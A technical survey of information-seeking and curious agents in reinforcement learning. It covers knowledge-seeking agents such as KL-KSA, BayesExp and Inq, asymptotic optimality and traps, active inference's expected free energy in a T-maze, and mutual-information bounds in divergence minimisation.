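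Each agent played with two different sets of beliefs. In the first, it knew the whole maze except for the position of the dispenser, which left it with about a hundred hypotheses. In the second, it also had to learn the layout, and it kept a separate belief about each tile. The table gives the average percentage of the maze explored, with the standard deviation across runs:

| Agent | Only the dispenser's position unknown | Separate belief about each tile |
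|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Square-KSA | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon-KSA | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

KL-KSA came first both times, but its lead in the first column had little to do with curiosity. Once an agent had found the dispenser, it had nothing more to learn. The entropy-seekers stayed there because the dispenser's irregular payouts were the only unpredictable thing left in the maze. KL-KSA valued every action at zero, so it chose actions at random, and some of them happened to take it to new tiles.

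The second column is better evidence. Finding the dispenser gave the agent no information about the other tiles, so KL-KSA still had a reason to visit them, and it covered over 90% of the maze in the first 100 steps. Even here, the agent was maximising only an approximation of its information gain. Aslanides took the estimated probability of a dispenser on each tile, rescaled these probabilities to sum to one, and used the entropy of the result.

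Shannon-KSA's low score in that column is probably partly due to the planner. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, explain that the planning method needs to know the largest reward an agent could receive. Shannon-KSA's reward, −log ξ(e), grows without limit as a percept becomes less likely, so the programmer has to make up a maximum. Square-KSA's reward, by contrast, always lies between −1 and 0.

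In the same software, both entropy-seekers collected more reward than an agent that was trying to maximise reward with the same prior and planner. Aslanides thought a bug was implausible but had no better explanation, so small differences between agents in these mazes deserve some caution.

### What KL-KSA is guaranteed to learn

Orseau and colleagues prove that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, doesn't treat noise as information, and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Its indifference to noise follows directly from the formula, as the television example shows. The claim about traps needs more care, and it is easier to judge by comparison with a later theorem about curious reward-seekers.

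The most striking of the three is that an information-seeker also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. An ordinary Bayesian learner comes to predict what follows from its own actions. AIXI, for instance, eventually learns the true value of its own policy, but it can remain wrong forever about an alternative it never tries.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, set out the reasoning for a related agent. If the prior has finite entropy, the agent has only a finite amount to learn. (They make sure of this by using a prior slightly steeper than 2^(−K).) An agent that keeps going after the most informative course of action must eventually run out of informative things to do. Now look at the sum Σ w(ν) KL(ν‖ξ) for any course of action. One of its terms belongs to the true environment, μ, and no term is negative,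 so

KL( μ ‖ ξ ) ≤ expected information gain / w(μ).

The left side measures how wrong the agent's prediction is. The agent's belief in the truth, w(μ), may fluctuate, but with probability 1 it never approaches zero. If μ has a weight of 0.01 and the most informative plan offers 0.0001 bits, then the agent's prediction for every plan of that length, including plans it never carries out, is within 0.01 bits of the truth.

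The agent may never become certain which world it is in. Aslanides gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No observation can count against it until Tuesday, and after that there will be another hypothesis with a later date. The agent still learns to predict any fixed number of steps ahead, because this doesn't require ruling out every hypothesis about the distant future.

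According to Aslanides, Orseau (2014) proved in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents* that KL-KSA is asymptotically optimal in general environments and that the entropy-seeking agents are asymptotically optimal in deterministic ones. An agent is asymptotically optimal if the value of its behaviour approaches the best that any agent could achieve from its current position, even one that knew the true environment. For these agents, value means future information (or future improbability). The guarantee sets no limit on how long the approach takes.

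### Using curiosity to earn more reward

Reward-seeking agents have a good reason to borrow from KL-KSA, because AIXI can stop exploring too early. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows how this happens with a choice between two buttons. Button 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Button 1 gives no reward until some unknown step, and a reward of 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to button 1 never giving a reward, and spreads the rest over possible starting times, with earlier ones more likely. It discounts reward by 10% for each step of delay.

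At the start, trying button 1 once is worth 0.59 and ignoring it is worth 0.5, so the agent should try it. Suppose the agent presses button 1 at step 100 and gets no reward. The probability that the button will never give a reward is now 102/103. Another try is worth at most 0.46, less than the 0.5 from staying with button 0. So the agent will never press button 1 again, even though the button may start giving rewards at step 101. The agent is acting correctly given its beliefs, but it may lose half of the available reward forever.

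Lattimore's BayesExp fixes this by maximising expected reward except when it could learn enough by exploring. At each decision, it calculates how much information KL-KSA would expect to gain over a certain number of steps. If the expected gain is above a threshold, it behaves like KL-KSA for that many steps and then checks again. The threshold falls towards zero over time, so the agent never permanently ignores something it could learn. Exploration still becomes rarer because there is only a finite amount of information to collect.

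BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal: the gap between its value and the best possible value, averaged over its lifetime, shrinks to zero. But its value drops whenever it commits to a long burst of exploration. For a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, the gap itself must shrink to zero, and for a long time nobody knew whether any agent could achieve this in every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter had already shown that no deterministic agent can.

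Cohen and colleagues' 2019 agent, called Inq (for "inquisitive"), uses randomness to solve the problem. At each step it considers the most informative expedition of every length m, including expeditions that it could have started up to m − 1 steps earlier. It takes the next step of each expedition with probability

min { 1/(m²(m+1)), η × expected information gain },

where η is a constant that sets how curious the agent is. The rest of the time it maximises expected reward. The first term in the brackets keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than one. Inq never commits itself to an expedition. To finish one that takes m steps, it has to choose the right continuation m times in a row, which seems inefficient but stops long expeditions from repeatedly ruining its value.

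The proof combines this rule with the limit on information. Suppose the probability of following some expedition kept returning to a level above a fixed positive number. Inq would then complete such expeditions again and again, and by the same rule it would expect each one to bring at least a fixed amount of information. The total would be infinite, but the agent had only a finite amount to learn. The probability of exploring must therefore fall to zero, and so must the information Inq expects to gain from exploring. By the inequality above, Inq then predicts the results of every course of action correctly and can choose the best one. Cohen and colleagues assume that the true environment is computable and that the agent doesn't become more and more far-sighted as it ages.

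In practice, Inq's advantage is modest. On 10 × 10 grids with a single dispenser, it performed about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling (a method that picks one hypothesis at random, acts on it for a while and then picks another). On 20 × 20 grids, it again matched BayesExp and did better than Thompson sampling. Exploring a maze well mostly means visiting new tiles, so we can't learn much from these tests about environments where the most informative action is hard to identify.

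### An agent that tries everything

A serious drawback of asymptotic optimality is that an agent can meet the standard by destroying itself on its first move, because it then earns nothing whatever it does, and no other behaviour would do better. Worse still, Cohen and colleagues' 2020 paper proves that if a strongly asymptotically optimal agent is in a world where it can't approach perfect reward forever, then every conceivable event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent.

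An event is accessible if the agent infinitely often gets a recognisable chance to start some plan of fixed length that would bring the event about with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this loss being incapacitated. For a person or an autopilot, it would also remove a great deal of ordinary ability.

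The proof rests on possibilities that the agent can't rule out. Suppose the agent has carried out some plan 50 times, with poor results. Some computable environment matches the real one so far, but gives the maximum reward forever once the agent has carried out the plan 51 times. An asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in that environment too, so it can't stop at 50. The same argument applies to any other number, so the agent tries every plan infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps returning. If one of those plans has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most 0.99ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows.

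Cohen and colleagues recall that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, and it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal. An asymptotically optimal agent can't leave such a question unanswered.

For weakly optimal agents, the theorem covers only opportunities that arise some fixed fraction of the time. The assumption about perfect reward matters less than it seems to, because BayesExp, Inq and the Thompson sampling agent all try everything whether or not it holds. Cohen and colleagues tested all three in 10 × 10 mazes where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, and the agents explored until they fell into one. A trapped agent received a reward of −30 at every step from then on.

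An agent called Mentee did better. It sometimes hands control to a mentor, who chooses the exploratory actions. It is more likely to do this when it expects to learn more about the environment and the mentor's habits. In the limit, Mentee earns at least as much as its mentor and almost never asks for help. In the maze with traps, the mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more than the mentor and the other agents, and asked for help on about 7% of steps. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor's choices, but it can still walk into a trap while pursuing reward.

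### Does KL-KSA really avoid traps?

BayesExp and Inq explore by imitating KL-KSA, which is supposed to avoid traps. How, then, do they end up in them?

The 2020 theorem doesn't apply directly to KL-KSA, because its proof relies on an imaginary environment that gives the maximum reward forever. No environment can do that if the reward is information and the prior has finite entropy. KL-KSA also has its own reason to avoid traps, since an agent stuck where nothing varies can't learn anything more. But this reason is only as strong as the value of what the agent could still learn elsewhere.

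Suppose KL-KSA is in a room that still holds 10 bits of information. The room has a door that is equally likely to lead to an empty cupboard or to a pit with no way out. Going through reveals which it is, a gain of 1 bit. If the agent goes through first, it expects 1 bit plus an even chance of the other 10, or 6 bits in all. If it studies the room first, it collects all 11, so a patient agent leaves the door until last. Once it has finished with the room, the door is the only remaining source of information, so the agent goes through, with an even chance of being trapped in the pit.

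KL-KSA avoids traps only in that it doesn't give up information for nothing. It will stay out of a known pit as long as there is anything else to learn. But if it is unsure whether something is a pit, entering could teach it the answer. An agent that is guaranteed to predict the results of actions it hasn't taken must enter, unless it can find the answer some other way. With a small class of hypotheses, KL-KSA may eventually enter even a known pit, because once it has learned everything, all actions score zero, and an agent that breaks ties at random (as Aslanides's does) may choose to enter.

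Two further things probably hurt BayesExp and Inq in the maze with traps. They planned only six steps ahead, so when they evaluated being trapped, they counted only the information they would lose over those six steps. They also started without knowing where the traps were.

### What depends on the prior

AIXI can fail in the opposite direction if it starts with the wrong prior. Leike and Hutter devised a "dogmatic" prior that gives every hypothesis some weight but keeps the agent from ever testing its main belief. Aslanides built an example in which the agent is nearly sure that the tiles around it are traps. It would lose 5 points a step forever in a trap, but only 1 a step by waiting in the corner. It waits there for the whole run, although the maze contains no traps.

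KL-KSA would leave that corner. It learns nothing by waiting, so moving is better if there is even a small chance that the next tile is safe. The same willingness to test a pessimistic belief would also lead it through the door to the pit.

The prior still has a large influence on what KL-KSA does over any realistic period. It determines how much weight the agent gives each hypothesis, and so which disagreements between hypotheses are worth settling first. In Aslanides's mazes, changing what the agent was uncertain about raised its coverage from 77% to 99%. Using the weights 2^(−K) still involves choosing a prior, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language.

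A more basic requirement is that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment. The inequality that guarantees correct predictions divides by the weight of the true environment, so it guarantees nothing if that weight is zero. The agent can also fail to become indifferent to noise. Suppose it believes that a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal probability, when the coin is really fair. Each head multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. In an endless series of fair tosses, the numbers of heads and tails become equal infinitely often. Each time, the odds return to even and the agent again expects 0.53 bits of information from the next toss, so it never permanently loses interest in the coin. An agent that had included a fair coin among its hypotheses would soon lose interest.

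The requirement is mild when the list includes every computable environment, and Cohen and colleagues (2019) call it "very unassuming". The formal model is still idealised in one way. Aslanides points out that it treats the agent and its environment as separate, whereas a real agent is part of the world it is learning about. In the model, for example, an agent that has fallen into a pit still receives percepts and updates its beliefs.

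### Why no computer can run it

Putting every computable environment on the list makes the agent itself impossible to compute. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a short argument for the simpler case of an ideal predictor, which predicts a string of binary digits but takes no actions. Suppose a program could calculate the predictor's probabilities. Another program could then run it and always output the digit that was assigned the lower probability. The predictor would give the first t digits of this string a probability of at most 2^(−t), which is less than one in a million after 20 digits. But because a program produces the string, the string is one of the predictor's own hypotheses, and the predictor can never give it a probability below that hypothesis's initial weight. For large enough t, 2^(−t) is smaller than that weight,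 which is a contradiction.

A program can approach some incomputable quantities by producing better and better guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, though nobody can tell when they have settled. Leike and Hutter show that when KL-KSA and Shannon-KSA plan to a finite horizon, a program can approach behaviour as close to optimal as one likes in this way. Even this kind of program may be unable to produce exactly optimal behaviour. Leike and Hutter also construct a version of BayesExp that a program can approach and that is still weakly asymptotically optimal. Inq has the stronger guarantee of strong asymptotic optimality, which no computable agent can achieve in every computable environment.

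With a finite list of hypotheses, KL-KSA becomes an ordinary program, but it needs a lot of computation. At each simulated step, the planner has to update every hypothesis and then go through the whole list again to find the entropy. Aslanides calculates that the worst-case amount of computation grows with the square of the number of hypotheses. A hundred hypotheses are manageable, but if the agent doesn't know which tiles of a 6 × 6 maze are walls, there are 2³⁶ possible mazes, or about 70 billion. Aslanides and colleagues note that just listing them would exhaust a computer's memory.

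## A maze agent that weighs information against reward

KL-KSA seeks only information, while BayesExp and Inq switch between seeking information and seeking reward. An agent can instead measure both on the same scale and choose the action with the best total. Active inference, a theory of perception and behaviour that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed with many colleagues, describes such agents.

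The standard demonstration is a T-shaped maze. Friston and colleagues used it in 2015, and Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues used it again in *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility* (2021) to compare agents with and without a drive for information. A simulated mouse starts at the centre. Cheese is equally likely to be in the left or right arm, and a black or white cue in the lower arm shows which. The mouse has two moves, and it can't leave the left or right arm once it enters. The correct arm gives a reward 98% of the time and the wrong arm 2% of the time.

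The internal state S is the position of the cheese, a hidden state of the world. The mouse knows everything else about the maze, including these probabilities.

### From free energy to expected free energy

An active inference agent has a model of how hidden states change and what observations they produce. When an observation o arrives, the agent looks for the belief q(s) that minimises its variational free energy,

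F = KL( q(s) ‖ p(s|o) ) + log(1/p(o)).

The first term measures how far the belief is from the exact posterior, and the second is the surprise of the observation. Each term can be hard to compute on its own, but the agent can compute their sum from its model.

The valve sensor from the first section reads "shut" with probability 0.18. An agent that sees "shut" and keeps its old belief of 0.9 has a free energy of 3.00 bits. Surprise accounts for 2.47 of these bits, and the other 0.53 come from keeping the belief at 0.9 when it should now be 0.5. Correcting the belief lowers the free energy to 2.47 bits. No belief can lower it further, because the reading has already happened.

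Actions, however, can affect which observations come next. Friston's free energy principle holds that anything that continues to exist must keep its surprise low over time. A fish that is often out of water, for example, will soon die. To plan by this principle, an agent needs a version of free energy for observations it hasn't made yet, and active inference uses one called expected free energy.

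Active inference expresses the agent's goals as a probability distribution over observations, p*(o), which gives high probability to the outcomes the agent wants. *Generalised free energy and active inference* explains that the reward for an observation is the logarithm of this probability. Sajid and colleagues gave finding the cheese a value of 6, picking the wrong arm −6, and everything else zero. These values are natural logarithms, so this section measures information in nats (one bit is 0.69 nats).

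### Two ways to split the formula

The expected free energy of an action a is

G(a) = Σ p(s,o|a) [ log p(o|a) − log p*(o) − log p(o|s) ].

Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, take this apart one logarithm at a time. The first gives minus the entropy of the observation, the second compares predictions with preferences, and the third gives the noise:

G(a) = −H(O) − Σ p(o|a) log p*(o) + H(O|S).

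Now put the two entropies together. H(O) − H(O|S) is the mutual information I(S;O), so

G(a) = −Σ p(o|a) log p*(o) − I(S;O).

The sum, without its minus sign, is the expected reward, which this literature calls pragmatic value, and the mutual information is the epistemic value. An agent that minimises G therefore maximises expected reward plus mutual information. Mirza, Adams and colleagues (2016), in *Scene Construction, Visual Foraging, and Active Inference*, also identify epistemic value as the mutual information between hidden states and observations.

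The entropy can also go with the preferences. The first two terms then form a KL divergence, and

G(a) = KL( p(o|a) ‖ p*(o) ) + H(O|S).

Here risk is the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it wants, and ambiguity is the irreducible noise, H(O|S). The agent seems to be avoiding both in this form and seeking two good things in the other, but the total is the same.

For the mouse's first move, the cue is worth exactly 1 bit, because it settles a fifty-fifty question. Entering an arm is almost as informative. The mouse is equally likely to find a reward or not, so H(O) is 1 bit, and the arm's 2% error rate makes H(O|S) 0.14 bits. That leaves 0.86 bits. In nats, the two splits come out as follows:

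| First move | Pragmatic value | Epistemic value | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the centre | −6.70 | 0 | 6.70 | 0 | 6.70 |
| Enter an arm | −6.70 | 0.60 | 6.00 | 0.10 | 6.10 |
| Visit the cue | −6.70 | 0.69 | 6.00 | 0 | 6.00 |

The pragmatic value is the same in every row because an arm offers equal chances of 6 and −6, which average to zero. The 6.70 is a constant that makes the preferred probabilities sum to one. So the preferences don't affect the first move. The agent favors the cue over an arm only because the cue is slightly more reliable.

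### What the simulated mice did

Sajid and colleagues let their agents choose among ten plans of two moves each. The standard method scores each step of a plan and adds up the scores. Leaving out the constant, which is the same for every plan, the totals are:

| Plan | Reward | Information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the centre twice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay, then enter an arm (left or right) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
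| Stay, then visit the cue | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Visit the cue, then return to the centre | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Enter an arm (left or right) and remain there | 0 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Visit the cue, then enter an arm (left or right) | 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Visit the cue and remain there | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The three highest-scoring of the ten plans start with the cue. But the top plan is to sit beside the cue and never look for cheese, and its score counts the same bit of information twice. The method counts it twice because it predicts where the mouse will be after each move, but not how the mouse's beliefs will have changed.

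The mistake does no harm here, because the mouse scores its options again after the first move. Suppose the cue shows that the cheese is on the left. The left arm is now worth 0.98 × 6 − 0.02 × 6, or 5.76. The right arm is worth −5.76 and staying put is worth zero. The mouse can get no more information from the maze, so it goes left.

In the simulation, the full agent visited the cue and then the cheese in all 50 trials. It did so even though the cheese was in the same arm in 46 of them, because Sajid and colleagues had given it no way to learn from earlier trials. In *Making the Environment an Informative Place* (2019), an agent that could learn across trials eventually stopped checking the cue.

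An agent with only the information term also went to the cue. It then stayed there or returned to the centre, since it had nothing left to learn and its objective included no reward for finding the cheese.

The agent with only the reward term was equally likely to start by visiting the cue or by staying at the centre. If it happened to visit the cue, it used what it saw and went to the arm the cue pointed to. If it stayed at the centre, it chose its second move without knowing where the cheese was. (By the figures above, entering an arm straight away should have tied with the other first moves. The agent never did so, and its preferences alone don't explain why.)

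Mirza and colleagues used the same formula for a task that depends more on information. Their simulated viewer looks at one of four places at a time and must work out which of three scenes it is seeing. They included preferences mainly so that the viewer would report its answer once it was confident enough.

### A reward-maximiser also visits the cue

The simulation doesn't support Sajid and colleagues' conclusion that an agent maximising expected utility behaves sub-optimally because it ignores informative cues. Their reward-only agent compared fixed sequences such as "cue, then left" and "cue, then right". Each of those leads to the cheese half the time, so each is worth zero. The agent never evaluated the plan "cue, then whichever arm the cue shows". That plan is worth 5.76 in reward alone, while every plan that doesn't use the cue is worth zero, so a reward-only agent that evaluated it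 would go straight to the cue.

A planner is closed-loop if it accounts for how it will respond to future observations, and open-loop if it doesn't. Wei (2024) points out in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* that the best closed-loop policy for maximising reward already balances exploration against exploitation, with no information term. Standard active inference uses an open-loop planner, and the information term rewards it for gathering information whose later use it doesn't plan for.

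Wei proves a bound on how much reward an agent can lose by minimising expected free energy instead of following the best closed-loop policy, and shows that the epistemic term narrows the gap left by open-loop planning. This is a good practical reason to include the term, because the number of futures a closed-loop planner must consider can grow enormously, as it does in searches for a smell.

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, reach a compatible result within active inference. They show that the standard scheme can guarantee the reward-maximising action only when it plans a single step ahead. A newer scheme, sophisticated inference, can guarantee it over any finite number of steps, because it works out what the agent would believe, and then do, after each possible observation. A mouse using sophisticated inference gives the plan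 of following the cue a score of 6.45, with 5.76 for the cheese and 0.69 for the information. A reward-maximising mouse gives the same plan 5.76, and both mice follow the cue.

The maze therefore can't show whether an agent values information for its own sake.

### Information gain and the value of information

Wei's analysis defines the value of information as the extra reward an agent can expect from acting on what it observes, a definition that goes back to Ronald Howard's work in 1966. If the mouse would otherwise guess an arm, the cue's value is 5.76, a figure that depends on what the mouse can do with the information. The cue's information gain is 0.69 nats, which depends only on how uncertain the mouse was before seeing it.

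An observation can carry a lot of information and still have zero value for the decision. For example, a noticeboard in the maze could show which of 1,024 equally likely events has happened in some other maze. Reading it brings 10 bits of information, or 6.93 nats, but doesn't help the mouse find cheese, so a reward-maximiser ignores it. A sophisticated mouse with two moves scores following the cue to the cheese at 6.45 and reading both the noticeboard and the cue at 7.62, so it reads both and never goes for the cheese.

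Subtracting noise doesn't prevent this, because the noticeboard isn't noisy. It carries information about a real hidden state, as long as the mouse's model includes it. The noticeboard would have zero epistemic value if the mouse modeled the display as random symbols.

The result also depends on how strongly the mouse wants cheese. If the preferences were 12 and −12, following the cue would score 12.21 and the mouse would collect the cheese. Supporters of active inference see it as an advantage that reward and information share one unit, but whoever sets the preferences decides how much weight reward gets relative to information. Wei warns that the information term can distract an agent from its task, because it gives the agent credit for reducing uncertainty whether or not that helps.

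An experiment could separate the two motives by requiring the agent to give up reward for useless information. Suppose a cue reveals only the colour of a lamp in another maze, black or white with equal probability. A reward-maximiser won't give up anything to see it. An agent that minimises expected free energy will give up as much as 0.69 on the preference scale, about 6% of the difference between finding the cheese and picking the wrong arm. Offering the ordinary cue after the mouse has committed to an arm would be a similar test.

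Changing how much the mouse cares about cheese gives another test. If it cares twice as much, the most a reward-maximiser will give up for the useful cue doubles from 5.76 to 11.52. The most an agent will give up to learn the lamp's colour stays at 0.69 however much it likes cheese.

Some published simulations that resemble this kind of test don't settle the question. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* (2016) models an animal that can imagine going down an arm before it chooses. When both arms held a reward, the simulated animal favoured going straight to one over imagining first, because imagining carried a penalty and delayed the reward. A reward-maximiser would stop imagining for that reason, but so would an agent with an intrinsic drive if these drawbacks outweighed the value it placed on the information. Both kinds of agent would also stop visiting a cue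 once they knew the answer.

### Does the information term follow from the free energy principle?

Many reinforcement learning programs add an exploration bonus to their reward. Supporters of active inference have claimed that their information term has a deeper origin. *Planning and navigation as active inference* (2018) argues that agents must minimise surprise and that, because average surprise is uncertainty, they must choose plans that minimise expected surprise, or expected free energy when they can only approximate it. A related argument is that an agent that didn't expect to minimise free energy in the future wouldn't be a free-energy-minimising agent.

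Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, object that expected free energy isn't variational free energy moved into the future. They make that move themselves, changing as little as possible. The agent's model, tilted towards its goals, is p*(o,s), and since future observations are unknown, they average over the ones the agent predicts. They call the result the free energy of the future:

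average of [ log p(s|o) − log p*(o,s) ].

Expected free energy has log p(s|a) in place of log p(s|o). In other words, it uses the belief before the observation where variational free energy uses the belief after it. The average difference between those two logarithms is the information gain, so

expected free energy = free energy of the future − I(S;O).

On this account, the drive for information comes from how expected free energy is defined, not from minimising free energy.

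Millidge and colleagues go further and argue that an agent minimising the free energy of the future would explore as little as possible. When they split their formula into a reward term and an information term, information gain appears as a penalty. Ortega and Braun (2015), in *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting?*, had already suggested that such terms can be read as a penalty for processing information. Its effect depends on how the preferences are written. If the mouse has preferences only about observations, so that p*(o,s) is p*(o) × p(s|o), the penalty cancels out and only expected reward remains. Every first move then scores 6.70, so the mouse has no reason to visit or avoid the cue.

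The maze also shows a flaw in the short argument from surprise. Measured against the mouse's preferences, the expected surprise of the next observation is 6.70 whether the mouse goes to the cue or stays at the centre, yet going to the cue lowers expected free energy by 0.69. Going to the cue does lower the expected surprise of the observation after that, because the mouse is then much more likely to find cheese. But a reward-maximiser would go for the same reason, and this requires closed-loop planning rather than an information term. Millidge and colleagues expect that a principled account of exploration will have to model several connected time steps.

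Millidge and colleagues also propose a replacement, which minimises the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it prefers, over states and observations together. It has a clearer justification and keeps the information term. But it equals expected free energy minus H(O|S), so it cancels the penalty for ambiguity, and the cue and an arm then tie at 6.00. They describe the change as an additional reason to explore, but it also makes the agent favour noise again. An agent with no preferences among its observations would maximise H(O) and choose the random box over the valve sensor.

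Champion, Bowman and colleagues find a further difficulty in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2026). Risk can compare predicted and preferred observations, as it does above, or predicted and preferred states. The version with states has a published justification, which starts from an agent that reaches the states it prefers. Only the version with observations equals reward plus information, and Champion and colleagues find no rigorous justification for it. It is never larger than the version with states, but minimising the smaller of two quantities doesn't guarantee minimising the larger, so the justification doesn't carry over to the information term.

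Preferences about states and preferences about observations may not be compatible. Champion and colleagues give the example of an agent that prefers to see one reading 80% of the time but has a sensor that is right only 60% of the time. No preference about states could produce that result, because even if the right state were certain, the reading would appear only 60% of the time. The mouse has the same problem, since its preferences within an arm favour a reward over no reward by about 163,000 to 1 (e¹² to 1), but the best state of the maze delivers rewards at only 49 to 1. The mouse still works well because it uses only preferences about observations. Champion and colleagues stress that programs like this are coherent, and that problems arise from treating the different versions of the formula as interchangeable.

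Champion and colleagues discuss a different approach, a 2023 derivation from physics by Friston, Da Costa and others. It describes a system by the paths it is likely to take through its possible states. If random fluctuations are negligible, the versions of expected free energy coincide. But there is then almost no ambiguity, so the ambiguity term is redundant, as Friston and his co-authors acknowledge. They keep the term in applications so that agents seek out unambiguous situations and behave like the systems the derivation covers.

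This derivation covers only noise-free observations, where seeking unpredictability works just as well as seeking information, as it did for the knowledge-seekers in deterministic worlds. It doesn't justify the formula for noisy observations, where the formula is needed more because the two objectives lead to different behaviour. The two sides have also moved closer together. According to Champion and colleagues, researchers now recognise that variational and expected free energy are very different quantities, and the 2023 work also discusses the difference.

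In December 2025, Sweeney and colleagues made a more modest case for the formula. They showed that six established frameworks, including Bayesian decision theory and reinforcement learning, can be written using only some of the three terms in expected free energy. Dropping both entropies, for example, leaves expected utility. They mentioned the derivation from physics as evidence that the formula isn't arbitrary, but didn't rely on it. They treated minimising expected free energy as "a modeling postulate about the agent's decision rule", with the same standing as the assumption that agents maximise expected utility.

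## Deriving the information term from matching a target distribution

Expected free energy includes an information term by definition. In *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020) tried to derive the term from a simpler aim. Their agent learns and acts to bring the actual distribution of its observations and internal states closer to a target distribution. The paper contains no experiments. They argue that many existing objectives for agents, including information gain, are special cases of this one.

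### One divergence, two terms

Let p(o,s) be the distribution of observations and internal states that the agent and its environment really produce, and τ(o,s) the target. The agent minimises

KL( p(o,s) ‖ τ(o,s) ).

The agent can change the actual distribution p by revising its beliefs and choosing actions, but it can't change how the environment responds. The target τ is both the agent's model of the world and its preferences, since the agent uses τ to interpret observations and also tries to make outcomes match it. To specify a task, a designer can multiply the model by e^r, where r is the reward for an observation.

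To find the information term, write p(o,s) as p(s) p(o|s) and τ(o,s) as τ(o) τ(s|o). The divergence becomes

Σ p(o,s) log [ p(o|s) / τ(o) ] − Σ p(o,s) log [ τ(s|o) / p(s) ].

The left-hand sum is a preference term that measures how far the observations in each state are from the preferred ones. The right-hand sum, which Hafner and colleagues call an information bound, would equal I(S;O) if it contained the true posterior p(s|o) instead of the target's version, τ(s|o). Because this bound is subtracted, reducing the divergence tends to increase it.

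### What a poor model does to the information term

The bound is older than the framework. Barber and Agakov, in *The IM Algorithm* (2003), derived it for noisy communication channels, where a receiver often can't compute the exact posterior over messages. Take any approximate posterior q(s|o) and multiply and divide by it inside the logarithm:

I(S;O) = Σ p(s,o) log [ p(s|o) / p(s) ]
= Σ p(s,o) log [ q(s|o) / p(s) ] + Σ p(s,o) log [ p(s|o) / q(s|o) ].

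Adding up the last sum over s for each observation turns it into an average KL divergence, so

I(S;O) = bound + Σ p(o) KL( p(s|o) ‖ q(s|o) ).

The true mutual information minus the bound is the average KL divergence of the true posterior from the approximate one. A KL divergence can't be negative, so the bound never exceeds the true mutual information, and it equals it only when the two posteriors are the same.

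The valve sensor from the first section shows how much this can matter when the agent's model has the wrong accuracy for it:

| Accuracy in the agent's model | Information bound (bits) | Gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 90% (correct) | 0.21 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 99.9% | −0.28 | 0.49 |

Trusting the sensor too little or too much makes it look less informative than it is. With enough overconfidence, the bound becomes negative, which true mutual information never does. Barber and Agakov got negative bounds in a few poor results, which they left out of one of their plots.

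*Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) pairs the lower bound with an upper bound, whose gap from the true value is the same KL divergence with its two distributions swapped. For the agent that thinks the sensor is right 60% of the time, the two bounds place the true value between 0.07 and 0.36 bits. Unlike the lower bound, the upper bound requires the real probability of each observation in each state. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) notes that the lower bound includes the entropy of the variable being inferred, which is often unknown, but an agent that holds an explicit prior over S can calculate it.

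Barber and Agakov raised the bound by alternating between two steps. They improved the channel's encoding while holding the approximate posterior fixed, then fitted the posterior to the new encoding. In one test, they passed 196-pixel images of handwritten 1s and 8s through seven noisy on/off units and reconstructed recognisable digits from the output. An agent can do the equivalent by choosing actions whose results it can interpret, then getting better at interpreting them. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) applied the same bound to agents, which can estimate it by averaging over their own experience without calculating transition probabilities.

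Hafner and colleagues note that the bound tightens as the agent learns, so the agent gets better at finding information. But if the agent's model wrongly implies that the valve sensor is useless, the agent gives the sensor a score of zero and prefers any source with a positive score. It may then never collect the readings that would correct its model. *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025), which uses mutual information to make a robot's behaviour more varied, also argues that objectives built on such bounds can conflict with exploration.

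### Information about the past and the future

At any moment the agent has seen some observations and has yet to see others. Mutual information divides accordingly:

I(S; past and future) = I(S; past) + I(S; future | past).

The expected gains from two readings of the valve sensor added up in the same way. Hafner and colleagues apply the Barber and Agakov bound to each half separately, so both belief updates can be approximate.

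The agent can't change what it has already seen, so it can raise the past half only by making its internal states more informative about those observations. This is representation learning, as when a neural network learns to compress an image into a short code and reconstruct the image from it. In the future half, the agent can also choose its actions, so it seeks observations that will be informative about its internal states.

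Hafner and colleagues use the split to argue that any agent that learns a representation should also explore. Every future observation eventually becomes a past one. If an agent learns representations from past observations but doesn't seek informative new ones, its objective for an observation changes when the observation arrives. This is an argument from consistency, and it doesn't show that such an agent would do worse at anything in particular.

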